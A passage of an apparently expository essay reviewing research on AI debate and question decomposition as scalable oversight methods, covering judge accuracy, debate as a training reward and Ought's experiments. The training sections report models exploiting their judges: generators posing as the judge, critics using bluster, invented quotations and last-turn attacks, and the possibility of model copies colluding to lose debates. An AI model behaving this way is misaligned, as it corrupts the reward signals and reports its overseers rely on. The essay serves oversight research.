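By this point the evidence looked fairly bad for debate when no information was hidden from the judge. The most important contrary result comes from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, which used open consultancy as the baseline and let the judge see both the problem and the proposed answer.

The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require working out a rule from examples and applying it to a new grid. A stronger model, the proposer, wrote a solution. In consultancy, the proposer argued for that solution. In debate, a second copy of the stronger model, the critic, first decided whether it agreed with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct.

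The researchers scored judges by macro-F1 rather than accuracy. For solutions that really are correct, F1 is

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts correct solutions that the judge accepted, FP incorrect ones that it accepted, and FN correct ones that it rejected. A second F1 does the same for incorrect solutions, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. This penalises a judge that approves everything. A judge that always agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on the puzzles would be right 61 per cent of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.38.

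Debate improved macro-F1 over consultancy in three of five pairings of debater and judge. The gain was 14.0 points when Qwen3.5-35B judged Qwen3.5-122B on code, 14.0 when Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro on the puzzles, and 15.7 when Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6. Debate had no significant effect in two weaker pairings on code, gpt-oss-20B judging gpt-oss-120B and Qwen3-4B judging Qwen3.5-35B. When the researchers gave the judge in the larger Qwen pairing a simpler prompt, the gain fell to 7.3 points because consultancy did better. They treat the lower figure as more reliable.

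Where debate helped, the rate at which judges approved wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the rate at which they rejected right answers barely changed. This is useful when judgments serve as a training signal, because rewarding wrong answers teaches the model to produce more of them.

### The proposed condition

The researchers suggest that debate helps a judge under two conditions. First, the critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution. Second, the judge must check the critic's claims, for example by running through a proposed counterexample, and not just summarise who said what.

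Both held for the three successful pairings. In the other two, the critic was at most about a point better than the judge. The researchers also read the explanations behind correct verdicts. Judges in the successful pairings had done their own checking in at least 78 per cent of cases, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge had done so in 67 to 82 per cent of consultancies but only 16 to 31 per cent of debates, where it had another model's opinion to rely on.

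This explanation is plausible, but five pairings can only suggest a rule, and the researchers call it a hypothesis. There are ten ways to pick three pairings out of five, so a measurement unrelated to debate would still rank the three successes at the top one time in ten. The researchers compared several measurements, which makes a lucky fit more likely. In each pairing, either both parts of the condition were met or neither was, so the data can't show whether both are necessary. The three successes were also the most capable pairings, and the critic and judge always came from the same family of models.

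In June 2026, Elasky and colleagues added mathematics and reported gains over consultancy in five of what were now eight tests. Their table of macro-F1 scores includes another comparison that deserves more attention, in which the judge saw the solution with no arguments at all:

| Task | Debater and judge | Debate | Consultancy | Solution alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
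| Puzzles | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 0.833 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 0.791 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.741 | 0.729 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 0.690 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 0.746 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.541 | 0.625 |

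In mathematics, every judge did worse with the consultant's arguments than with no arguments. The gpt-oss judge counts as one of the five successes because it scored 6 points higher with debate than with consultancy, but it did just as well with no arguments as with debate. For the larger Qwen pairing, debate led consultancy by more than 15 points but led no arguments by 5. A sceptic has to explain the gains on the puzzles and the larger Qwen pairing's gain on code, because in those cases debate beat both consultancy and no arguments.

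### Is it debate?

A researcher who had worked on adversarial debate raised two objections to the June version. The first was that macro-F1 rewards a judge for being balanced, so it might favour debate even if neither kind of judge could tell right from wrong. Elasky and colleagues answered this well by recalculating the results with Youden's J, which is zero for any judge that guesses, however biased its guesses are. Debate's advantage was still significant in all five cases. Plain accuracy also improved, though by less: about 11 points for each of the puzzle pairings, 8 for the larger Qwen pairing on code, and 2.5 for the same pairing on mathematics.

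The second objection was that a critic who is free to agree is not an opponent, so the protocol is more like a grader with some extra structure. Elasky and colleagues accept that their debate is not adversarial and say they want to test both adversarial and non-adversarial debate under training. I think the objection is right, and the lack of an effect from rebuttals supports it.

For the three successful pairings, the judge reached the same verdict in 94 to 99 per cent of cases whether it saw the full debate or only the solution and the critic's opening statement. Similarly, counter-arguments did not help the judges in Parrish and colleagues' experiments, and neither Khan and colleagues nor Kenton and colleagues found that extra rounds made judges more accurate. The theory of debate depends on the exchange, in which each reply narrows the dispute until the judge can settle it. These experiments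 mostly tested the value of a second opinion, so they provide little evidence for or against that theory.

In the successful pairings, judges scored within 3 points of the critic, which suggests that they largely adopted its view. Elasky and colleagues suspect in their June post that much of this agreement is rubber-stamping. For the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it labelled correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. A judge that copied the critic would have scored 1 and 0, so this one resisted some of the critic's mistakes. Part of the drop must come from the questions, since critics go wrong on the hard ones. The experiment gave the critic no reason to mislead the judge, so it can't show how the judge would cope with a critic that had one.

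### People and models who start out wrong

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Neither the judges nor the debaters had a text to consult, so the gap between them was in what they already knew.

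Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent (p = 0.028), while assigned consultancy did not help (51.3 to 48.8 per cent). The gain from debate is substantial, but the researchers largely set the starting point themselves. They arranged for about half the judges to hold a false general belief about the topic, and wrote the statements so that this belief would lead to the wrong choice. This made a starting score near or below 50 per cent likely, whatever the public knows about the topic.

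The debate group finished at 57.6 per cent correct. The percentages imply a group of roughly 90 people, which gives a margin of error of about 10 points, wide enough to include the 50 per cent expected from a coin toss. The consultancy group finished 9 points lower, but with groups this small the difference could easily be chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that debate moved people towards the truth, but weak evidence that they were reliable by the end.

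Verdicts were more accurate when they were combined across judges or filtered by confidence. When Carro and colleagues combined the votes of several judges who had read the debate, accuracy rose from 43.1 to 62.5 per cent, and to 65.3 per cent when more confident judges were given more weight. Discussion among the judges after the debate added nothing. Verdicts held with at least 75 per cent confidence were right 74 per cent of the time. Khan and colleagues had similarly found that accuracy was 94 per cent after they dropped the less confident verdicts, which left about two-thirds of the questions. An overseer who can set aside doubtful cases may therefore get more from debate than the averages suggest, provided that the confident verdicts don't share the same errors.

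The results for model judges were mixed. With no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent after a debate. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, but the drop was just short of statistical significance. Two Gemini models and GPT-4o showed no significant change. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.

The title's contrast between people and weaker models is too simple. Most of the larger models answered at least 85 per cent of the questions correctly before the debate, so they had much less room to improve than people who started at 41 per cent. The researchers also told some models to hold a false belief, and several barely shifted from it, but they may just have been following instructions. The collapse of Gemma-3-4B is easier to interpret. Like the failure of Gemma 7B in 2024, it suggests that a judge can be too weak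 for debate to help, and may even do worse with it.

### What fits most of the results

The table gives debate's score first where there is a single figure to compare.

| Study | Judge | Hidden information | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | People | No, but 90 seconds to read | Quotations without arguments | No gain |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | People | No, but five minutes to read | Quotations without arguments | 72 against 75, not significant |
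| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | People | Yes | Assigned consultancy | 84 against 74 |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | People | Yes | Assigned consultancy | 78 against 80, not significant |
| Khan and colleagues | People | Yes | No help; assigned consultancy | 88 against 60 and 78 |
| Khan and colleagues | Models | Yes | No help; assigned consultancy | 76 against 48 and 54 |
| Kenton and colleagues | Models | Yes | No help | Gain for three of four judges |
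| Kenton and colleagues | Models | No | No help | Gain for one of four judges on written tasks |
| Rahman and colleagues | People | Yes, reference sources | Assigned consultancy | 70 against 60 |
| Recchia and colleagues | People | No text, but specialist subjects | Open consultancy | 73 against 69, not significant |
| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | Models | No | Open consultancy | Gain for three of five pairings |
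| Carro and colleagues | People | No text, but unfamiliar subjects | Own first answer | 58 against 41 |
| Carro and colleagues | Models | No | Own first answer | Mixed |

Whether the judge could see the text explains most of the results up to 2024. Debate helped judges who could not see it and did little for those who could. The successful pairings on code and puzzles are exceptions because those judges could see everything and still gained a lot.

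The results also fit a slightly different pattern, in which debate helps when it gives the judge something that she lacks and can check. Examples include a certified quotation from a story she hasn't read and an input that makes a program fail. A second interpretation of a story she can read herself doesn't meet this condition, nor does an argument about Lojban grammar that she cannot test. The main exception is the experiment by Carro and colleagues, in which human judges improved although they could check very little, but their final accuracy was still close to chance.

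If this pattern is right, a wider capability gap has two opposite effects. A critic that is far more capable than the judge will almost certainly have something useful to tell her, but she will find it harder to check. Kenton and colleagues began to test which effect is larger by keeping the judge fixed and varying the debaters from Gemma 7B up to Gemini 1.5 Pro. On the written tasks with nothing hidden from the judge, stronger debaters made little difference to her accuracy. But the main judge was Gemini 1.5 Pro, so no debater was a more capable model than the judge. The results were roughly similar with Gemini 1.0 Pro as the judge, but it was only one version behind the best debater, so the test provides little evidence about wide gaps.

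## Debate as a training signal: what optimisation does to it

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a training method, so experiments that only count a judge's right verdicts leave out the training. Two copies of a model would debate each other many times, each learning from its wins and losses. The trained model would then answer without a debate, though it could still simulate one to strengthen its answer. The researchers hoped that honest argument would be the best strategy and that ordinary training would find it and stay there. They also noted that training might not stay there, because honest debaters could forget how to deal with lies and then lose to the next debater that happened to lie.

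NYU's Alignment Research Group justified training debaters on the grounds that only training shows how models adapt to the goal of winning and whether the protocol still works under that optimisation.

Training also changes what researchers should measure. The judge's accuracy is the right measure when the verdict is the final output, but in training the verdict is only a reward, and the output is the trained model's first answer. An inaccurate judge can still provide a useful reward. Suppose 80 per cent of a model's answers are right, and the judge accepts 20 per cent of the right answers and 5 per cent of the wrong ones. The judge is correct only 35 per cent of the time, but a right answer earns four times as much reward as a wrong one on average, so training still pushes the model towards right answers. A judge that accepted every answer would be correct 80 per cent of the time, but the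 model would learn nothing from it because right and wrong answers would earn the same reward.

### Early training on hidden stories

In 2024, Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael reported the first clear gain from training, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Their debaters were small Llama 3 models that could read a story hidden from the judge. At each turn the model wrote two speeches, and the researchers continued the debate to its end from each. They trained the model to prefer the speech that left the judge more confident in the model's side. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had fine-tuned on human verdicts, because the original agreed with a lone consultant 72 per cent of the time.

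Judges were about 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with debaters that had only imitated earlier transcripts. Training a consultant in the same way produced no similar gain. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story, while the consultants seemed to quote less and mostly repeated themselves. The consultants had also learned tricks that worked on one judge. When Arnesen and colleagues used an untrained GPT-4o as the judge instead, the correlation between win rates under the two judges was 0.98 for the debaters but only 0.51 for the consultants.

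This was encouraging, but the story was hidden from the judges, a setting in which debate had already worked. The researchers also told each debater which answer to defend, so the experiment could not show whether training makes a model choose better answers. There was also little sign of real argument, since judges were just as accurate after one round, before either debater had replied to the other, as after two.

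### A generator, a critic and a frozen judge

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues measured the trained model's own answers on problems where nothing was hidden from the judge. In each round of training, a generator receives a mathematics problem about as hard as those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, reasons in private and writes out a solution. A critic writes a short critique of the solution. A weaker judge model then reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the generator's final answer is right.

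The researchers run the judge eight times. The generator's reward, r, is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. If six of the eight verdicts accept the solution, the generator gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25. (A critique that runs over its word limit loses some reward in proportion to the excess. A player that fails to set out its private reasoning in the required format gets −1 in place of its whole reward.)

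One model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, acts as both generator and critic under different instructions and learns from both roles. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stays fixed throughout training. On its own, it solves about two-thirds of the problems. The generator starts slightly below that and soon overtakes the judge. The researchers use the correct answers only to measure performance, except in one comparison run where the answer key replaces the judge. The main baseline is the same training with the judge but no critic.

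To see whether the judge was being fooled, they tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between its verdicts and the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP and FP count the right and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and TN and FN count the wrong and right solutions that it rejects. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 9 of the 30 wrong ones. The MCC is then 0.61. If the generator later learns to make everything look convincing, so that the judge accepts 68 right solutions and 24 wrong ones, the average reward rises from 0.72 to 0.92 while the MCC falls to 0.29.

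Much the same happened in the baseline. The reward kept rising, the judge's MCC fell steadily, and the generator's accuracy rose and then fell. The generator had learned to add remarks in which it posed as the judge or as a critic. Before training was a third complete, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained such remarks. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial.

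With a critic, the posing did not appear, although the generator still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The judge's MCC held up for much longer, and accuracy levelled off instead of falling. Two simpler changes to the set-up did not help. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions led to faster hacking, and making the generator write numbered steps lowered its accuracy.

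### What the 45 per cent consists of

Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered 45 per cent of the performance gap. The figure comes from the highest accuracy that each kind of training reached on problems held back from training:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.63 |
| Judge after a critique | 74.74 |
| Answer key | 77.30 |

PGR = (74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

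The model trained with debate solved about two more problems in every hundred. The percentage sounds large because it is a share of the gain from using the answer key, which was less than five points.

The ceiling is also uncertain because it comes from a single run. The researchers' 95 per cent interval for it extends down to 75.85. If the true ceiling were that low and the other two scores were unchanged, the PGR would be 0.66. If it were equally far above the estimate, the PGR would be 0.34. The two-point gain is based on four debate runs, with somewhat different settings, and three baseline runs. The researchers calculate a 99.9 per cent probability that debate has the higher peak, but they concede that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

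Accuracy after the peak matters more than the peak itself, because a developer can identify the peak only if she has an answer key. Without one, she sees only the reward, which keeps rising after accuracy has begun to fall, so she can't tell when to stop training. If she trains for too long, the model loses some of what it had learned when she uses the judge alone, but ends up near the best the method can do when she uses debate. Debate's practical advantage could therefore be well above two points.

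Slower training partly confounds this comparison. To keep debate training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch taught the generator to solve problems. The generator therefore changed less at each step than it did in the baseline, which alone would delay the hacking. A baseline run at the lower learning rate would show by how much. However, the long plateau in accuracy under debate is hard to explain by slow learning alone. Accuracy had levelled off by about 40 per cent of the way through training, and when the researchers played earlier and later versions of the generator and critic against each other, they found little sign that either improved after that point.

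### The critic also learned to exploit the judge

In preliminary runs without the word limit, the critic won nearly every debate, and Kenton and colleagues add in their blog post that the generator's accuracy then collapsed. This makes sense because, if the critic wins whatever the generator writes, a right solution gets no more reward than a wrong one, and the generator has nothing to learn from.

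The researchers then capped critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs. All three limits prevented the collapse, though at 150 words the critic sometimes still dominated. Even with a cap, the critic used bold type and capital letters, and complained about ambiguous wording in the problems. In one version of the experiment, the researchers told the critic to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. It conceded often at first but rarely by late in training, because conceding earned it no reward.

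Kenton and colleagues see some of this as acceptable. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence lawyer, who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. Only the generator's first answer is used in the finished product, so a dishonest critique does no harm by itself, but it does if it leads the judge to reject right answers about as often as wrong ones. The 150-word cap also has a drawback, because a subtle mistake may take longer to explain. The researchers think that training with debate will probably lead the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Carro and colleagues call preventing this an open challenge.

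A further result suggests why judge hacking spreads so easily. When the researchers trained models on only a fifth of the problems, the model that learned from the answer key did much worse on new problems than on those it had practised. For models that learned from a judge, the gap in reward between practised and new problems was smaller. The likely reason is that a trick for impressing the judge works on almost any problem, whereas a piece of mathematics works on only a few. If so, a small number of tasks on which the judge can be fooled could teach a model a habit it uses everywhere.

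### An extra round for a weaker judge

The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than fifty words. It could then hardly solve the problems itself and had to rely on the debate. With no critic, the generator quickly learned to exploit this judge. Adding a critic slowed the exploitation. Letting the generator reply to the critic had made no difference with the normal judge, but with the weakened judge it slowed the exploitation further, and accuracy came close to what the normal judge had achieved with a critic and no reply.

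This result is some of the better evidence that the exchange in a debate can matter. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* had found that rebuttals did not improve a judge's accuracy when the debaters were untrained, but left open whether they would help in training. In this experiment they did help, for a judge with plenty of room to improve. But in the transcripts of debates before the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the generator answered in capitals and accused the critic of lying. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics after reading both.

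In another experiment, the researchers instructed the generator to give wrong answers. It did so at first, and once wrote that it was supposed to be giving a wrong answer. Training soon overrode the instruction, with or without a critic, because solving the problem was an easier way to win. The generator then reached about the same peak as without the instruction. This is reassuring about models instructed to deceive, but it is weak evidence about a model that has learned to deceive for reasons of its own, and the researchers call it a mild test.

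### Better answers from a worse judge

Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026 with a less encouraging result. Qwen3-30B served as both generator and critic on problems from MATH, an older set of competition questions, and Llama 3.1 8B was the judge. The generator's accuracy rose to a level between that of a model trained with the judge alone and that of a model trained on the correct answers. But in the longer version of the debate, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

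The critic had learned to use harsh, emotional language, which worked whether or not a solution had a flaw. In the longer debates, it also learned to say in its first turn that the solution looked correct and then attack it in its last turn, when the generator could no longer reply. When Wells and colleagues used a judge as capable as the debaters, the decline was slower but still happened.

Answers could improve even as the judge got worse because training compares several attempts at the same problem. If the judge rejects most correct solutions but nearly all wrong ones, the correct ones still earn higher rewards on average. The improvement would stop if the critic became so persuasive that the judge rejected everything.

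These results differ less from Google DeepMind's than they appear to. Both teams saw better answers, and both saw the critic exploit the judge. One team tightly limited the critic's words, and the other found no remedy in its published experiments. The easier problems probably made matters worse for Wells and colleagues, because when most solutions are already right, the critic can gain more reward by misleading the judge than by finding real mistakes. If 95 solutions in 100 are right, an honest critic can win at most five debates, and nearly all the other reward available comes from getting right solutions rejected. If only 60 are right, it can win 40 debates honestly.

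Wells and colleagues showed results from a single random seed, and they had put more work into the debate prompts than the baseline prompts. They don't claim to have established which method is better. The judge hacking is easier to believe than the ranking of methods, because it appeared with two different judges and is clearly visible in the transcripts.

### Does the critic need training?

Training a critic is meant to give the generator an opponent that improves as it does. In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a scalable oversight research group, tested how much this adds. Training runs are expensive, so the group imitated them by selecting from many samples. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 rebuttals to every critique, which cost about $500 a question. A weaker model acted as judge and scored the results. Picking the solution that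 the judge scores highest out of n random draws imitates training the generator, and picking the most damaging critique imitates training the critic.

If the 50 solutions are ranked from the judge's least favourite (1) to its favourite (50), the chance of picking the one with rank k is

(k/50)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/50)ⁿ

With one draw, every solution has a 2 per cent chance of being chosen. The chance for the judge's favourite rises to about 18 per cent with ten draws and about 33 per cent with twenty. The researchers can therefore increase the optimisation pressure on one side without changing the other.

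On ten programming questions, selecting the solutions that the judge scored highly lowered accuracy, which shows that judge hacking can occur without any training. Adding a critic removed this effect. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and visual puzzles but lowered it on Lean proofs, where letting the generator think for longer worked better than debate. Selecting the most damaging critiques made no detectable difference on any of the three tasks. A follow-up analysis posted with the results found that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, while choosing the harshest critique added little in most cases.

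Arcadia's result seems to contradict Kenton and colleagues, who report that in preliminary runs a critic that did not learn was no better than having no critic, or worse. They conclude that the critic has to train alongside the generator. If Arcadia's result carried over to real training, developers would not need to train the critic, and most of the judge hacking by critics would disappear.

The result from choosing among twenty solutions may well not carry over to training, because such a choice can only bring out behaviour that the model already shows fairly often. A generator that trains against the same critic for thousands of steps can learn a way to get past the critic that it would almost never have found before, and can then use it on every question. Arcadia Alignment gives this as a limitation of its method.

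The test was also small, with only 28 questions. On two of the three tasks, a critic and a rebuttal already brought accuracy close to its maximum, so a better critic could add little. A stronger critic did help on five of the ten programming questions, because it found an input on which the program failed. On another, no critic could find such an input, and selecting harder made the result worse. The lack of a detectable difference makes a large average benefit unlikely on questions like these, but it doesn't rule out a modest one.

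### A protocol with guarantees that did not learn

In prover–estimator debate, a newer protocol, one player splits a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. Theorists have proved that, under certain assumptions, the protocol favours honest players even when a false argument is too complicated for anyone to refute. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train small Llama models with this protocol on questions about long stories.

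Neither player learned much. The estimator's guesses stayed noisy, and its accuracy hovered around 60 per cent. In one sample debate, it gave almost every claim a probability near 50 per cent, even though it had access to the story. The prover often produced smaller claims that had little to do with the larger one. Its rewards stayed around or below zero, and a measure of how far it had moved from the original model barely changed. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better than the original one-billion-parameter model.

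Guan and Hou argue that the failure isn't just a matter of scale, but exposes a structural mismatch between what the theory rewards and what models can learn through training. Their evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. They ran about a hundred iterations and updated the prover only every fifth one, so it received roughly twenty updates. A prover that has hardly changed cannot have learned to exploit anything, although their summary says that agents did. The models also started training unable to do the basic task of splitting a claim sensibly.

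The paper's claim that the results do not refute the protocol is better supported. The results show that a proof about perfect players does not establish how to train a real model to play that way. The reward has to be clear enough to learn from, and players that start out splitting claims badly may never find a strategy worth reinforcing.

Side by side, the four experiments from 2026 disagree less than their headlines:

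| Study | Debaters and judge | Tasks | Generator's answers | Judge or critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash class; Flash Lite | Hard mathematics, room to improve | Better, and stayed better | Judge held up while critiques were short |
| Wells and colleagues | Qwen3-30B; Llama 3.1 8B | Easier mathematics, close to saturated | Better | Judge rejected more right answers |
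| Arcadia Alignment | Mainly Claude Sonnet 4.6; open models | 28 questions on code, puzzles and proofs | Usually better with a critic | Stronger critic made no detectable difference |
| Guan and Hou | Llama, 1 to 8 billion parameters; larger models checked the final claims | Long stories | No clear learning | Estimator stayed unreliable |

Debate training gave the best result with the strongest models, on problems with room to improve, and the worst result with the weakest models. This fits the view that debate training needs capable models, but the studies also differ in protocol, training method and length, so nobody can tell how much of the difference in results comes from capability. Kenton and colleagues' results deserve more weight than the others because they trained fully, more than once, and on problems with room to improve.

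### Whether missing training explains the earlier null results

In 2024, defenders of debate attributed the disappointing results to untrained debaters. The 2026 results only partly support this explanation.

Debate did help on mathematics with nothing hidden from the judge, the kind of task on which untrained debaters had barely helped. But Kenton and colleagues found that the judge's MCC held steady as the debaters learned to argue, when it should have risen if poor arguments had caused the earlier failures. Debate did better by comparison because the judge without a critic got worse. The benefit of debate in their experiment is therefore mainly protection against a problem that training itself creates, which a test without training cannot show.

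The earlier experiments measured the wrong thing for this question, though their measurements may have been correct. Critiques may do little for a judge reading an ordinary solution but help a lot when the solution was written to fool her. The 2024 results are therefore somewhat weaker evidence against debate as a training method than they first appeared. The only evidence that trained debaters make their judges steadily better is the 4-point gain on hidden stories, and the judge got worse in Wells and colleagues' experiment.

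Defenders also complained about the judges, and that complaint looks stronger than the one about debaters. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, a critic that could tell right answers from wrong ones had great trouble convincing the judge, and trained critics turned to bluster because it worked. No experiment covered here trained the judge and debaters together and then measured the answers. Arnesen and colleagues tuned their judge first, but their debaters had no answers of their own to improve.

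### Tasks without an answer key

All of these experiments used questions with known answers, but debate is meant for tasks that have none, such as summarising a long document, carrying out open-ended research or weighing conflicting values. Kenton and colleagues consider whether the benefits carry over to such tasks the most critical open question. They expect these tasks to be harder to judge, since flattering or plausible arguments are more difficult to tell from sound ones when the answer can't be checked by calculation.

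The researchers also learned from the answer key that accuracy collapsed when critiques were long but not when they were short. Developers without a key would still notice a critic that wins almost every debate, but would find it much harder to notice one that wins half its debates by exploiting the judge.

Mathematics may have been the harder test in one respect, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, not whether the reasoning was. Even when a critic finds a real mistake, the answer may still be correct by luck, so the judge has to work the problem out to be sure. A good critique might be more decisive on a task where flawed reasoning counts directly against the solution, but nobody has tested this either.

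Researchers outside scalable oversight have tried other ways to train critics to be honest. In *RLAC* (2025), a critic predicts the most likely fault in a text or program, and an external check determines whether the fault is there. The critic earns nothing for a persuasive but false criticism, and the method beat its competitors on factual writing and code. But it needs faults that something other than the judge can check. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) describes a critic for tasks without such checks. This critic is rewarded when its criticism identifies a real weakness and the writer uses it to improve the text, rather than for winning an argument. A model still decides whether the text has improved, so a critic could in principle learn to exploit that model.

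Kenton and colleagues suggest starting on tasks without known answers by training a small model with a small judge, then treating the answers of a much stronger model, which takes no part in training, as correct. This would catch tricks that fool only the small judge but miss any that fool both models, and models trained on similar data are likely to share some weaknesses. So for the first results of this kind, people would need to check a sample of the answers, on questions where they can still tell which answers are right.

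Their larger hope is that accurate rewards will keep a model from becoming willing to cheat in general. This is also untested, because their experiments measured only whether answers to mathematics problems were right. They also note that debate gives an accurate signal only if both players try to win. Two copies of a model that already had its own aims could agree to lose debates to each other, so debate training would have to begin before the model was capable of that.

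## Splitting hard questions into checkable parts: what was found and why it was scaled back

Even when debaters narrow a dispute, the judge has to understand how the argument bears on the whole question. Decomposition requires less of each person, but it works only if hard questions can be split into parts that a limited supervisor can check. Ought tested this with human participants in 2018 and 2019 but stopped before it had an answer.

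### One question as a tree

Ought uses the example of a researcher who wants to know whether a medical trial was double-blind, meaning that neither the patients nor the researchers knew who got the real treatment. Slightly reworded, its tree of sub-questions looks like this:

- Was the trial double-blind?
  - Were the patients unaware of which treatment they got?
    - Did the control group get a placebo?
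      - Which paragraphs mention a placebo?
        - Does this paragraph report that patients received one?
    - Could patients tell which group they were in?
  - Were the researchers unaware too?

Someone who sees only one paragraph of the paper can answer the lowest question. Someone else can work out whether the patients were unaware using only the answers to the two questions about patients. Nobody has to read the whole paper, and a supervisor who doubts the final answer can check any single step.

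Splitting a question can fail because a piece is still too hard for the person who gets it or because the pieces leave something out. If the real pill tasted bitter and this appears only in an appendix on side effects, everyone could answer their own question sensibly and the combined answer would still be wrong.

### The first experiments

Ought began by building software. In a 2018 update, it described Mosaic, a web app for trees of questions, and Patchwork, a command-line program meant as the foundation for a better version. It had not yet run any serious experiments, and thought it should already have run some simple ones with several people.

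By the end of that year Ought had held seven one-hour sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI and similar organisations. In most sessions, participants worked on reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test, and had about 90 seconds for each piece of work. They solved only a few questions. Ought estimated that a question one person can answer in five to ten minutes takes a group at least one to two hours when they split it up, so a one-hour session was too short for most questions. It expected participants to solve the questions reliably with more time and practice, and wrote that decomposition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

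In a second experiment, people worked in sequence instead of in a tree. *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans, describes how 103 volunteer programmers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems solved by writing code. Each programmer had ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to someone who had not seen the problem before. They started 40 problems and solved four.

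The players had very little time, so this failure is less clear than it sounds. They worked 48 hours in total, or 72 minutes per problem, and Goldhaber and Evans estimate that one player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. The relay teams had about as long as a single person would need, and every newcomer spent part of that time reading. Fifteen problems had chains of five players or fewer. Some players could not have solved the problems alone either, so a failure might have had nothing to do with splitting up the work.

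The longest chain had 41 players and failed at least partly because of one wrong line of code, which was still there when the last player finished. People can use Project Euler to check whether an answer is wrong, but not to find the mistake, and ten minutes was too short to find it in a large program. Goldhaber, who led the project, said afterwards that there wasn't much to conclude about the larger scientific question.

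### From producing answers to checking them

In March 2019, Ought switched from asking people to produce answers in parts to asking them to evaluate expert answers in parts. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives a trivial example in which participants, instead of listing the nouns in a sentence, decide whether "dog" or "cat" is the better answer to a question about its nouns.

Ought had several reasons for the change. If experts or trained models can already answer a question well, it is wasteful to reproduce their ability through small steps. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku. Ought had also found that answering any interesting question in parts took an enormous tree of subquestions. Finally, a judgment about which answer is better can be used as a reward in training, whereas a worked example only gives a model something to imitate.

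The new experiments were much closer to debate. A judge had to decide what a reviewer on the music website Pitchfork thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts who had read the whole review gave different answers, one honest and one meant to deceive. The judge could ask them up to six questions. The experts gave two competing answers to each question, and a new judge chose between them in the same way. The software guaranteed that quotations were genuine. More than 60 people took part, working a total of over 150 hours a week.

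After several months, Ought said it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably. It had hoped that players would discover good ways of questioning the experts as they tried to win, but most of their strategies suited only this game. The trees also kept growing, and in an extreme case 22 people worked on 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching a verdict. Ought responded with a version in which the experts agreed to explore only one branch and concede the rest, as debate had done from the beginning to keep its arguments short.

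Ordinary mistakes were another problem. Suppose a judge gets each small decision right 95 per cent of the time, and a single wrong decision spoils the result. A tree with 42 decisions then gives the right result only about 12 per cent of the time. If five people vote on every decision and make their mistakes independently, the figure rises to about 95 per cent. Ought therefore began giving the same task to several people. Voting helps much less if people tend to make the same mistakes, and Ought saw signs of this in its next experiment.

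### Film reviews, one step at a time

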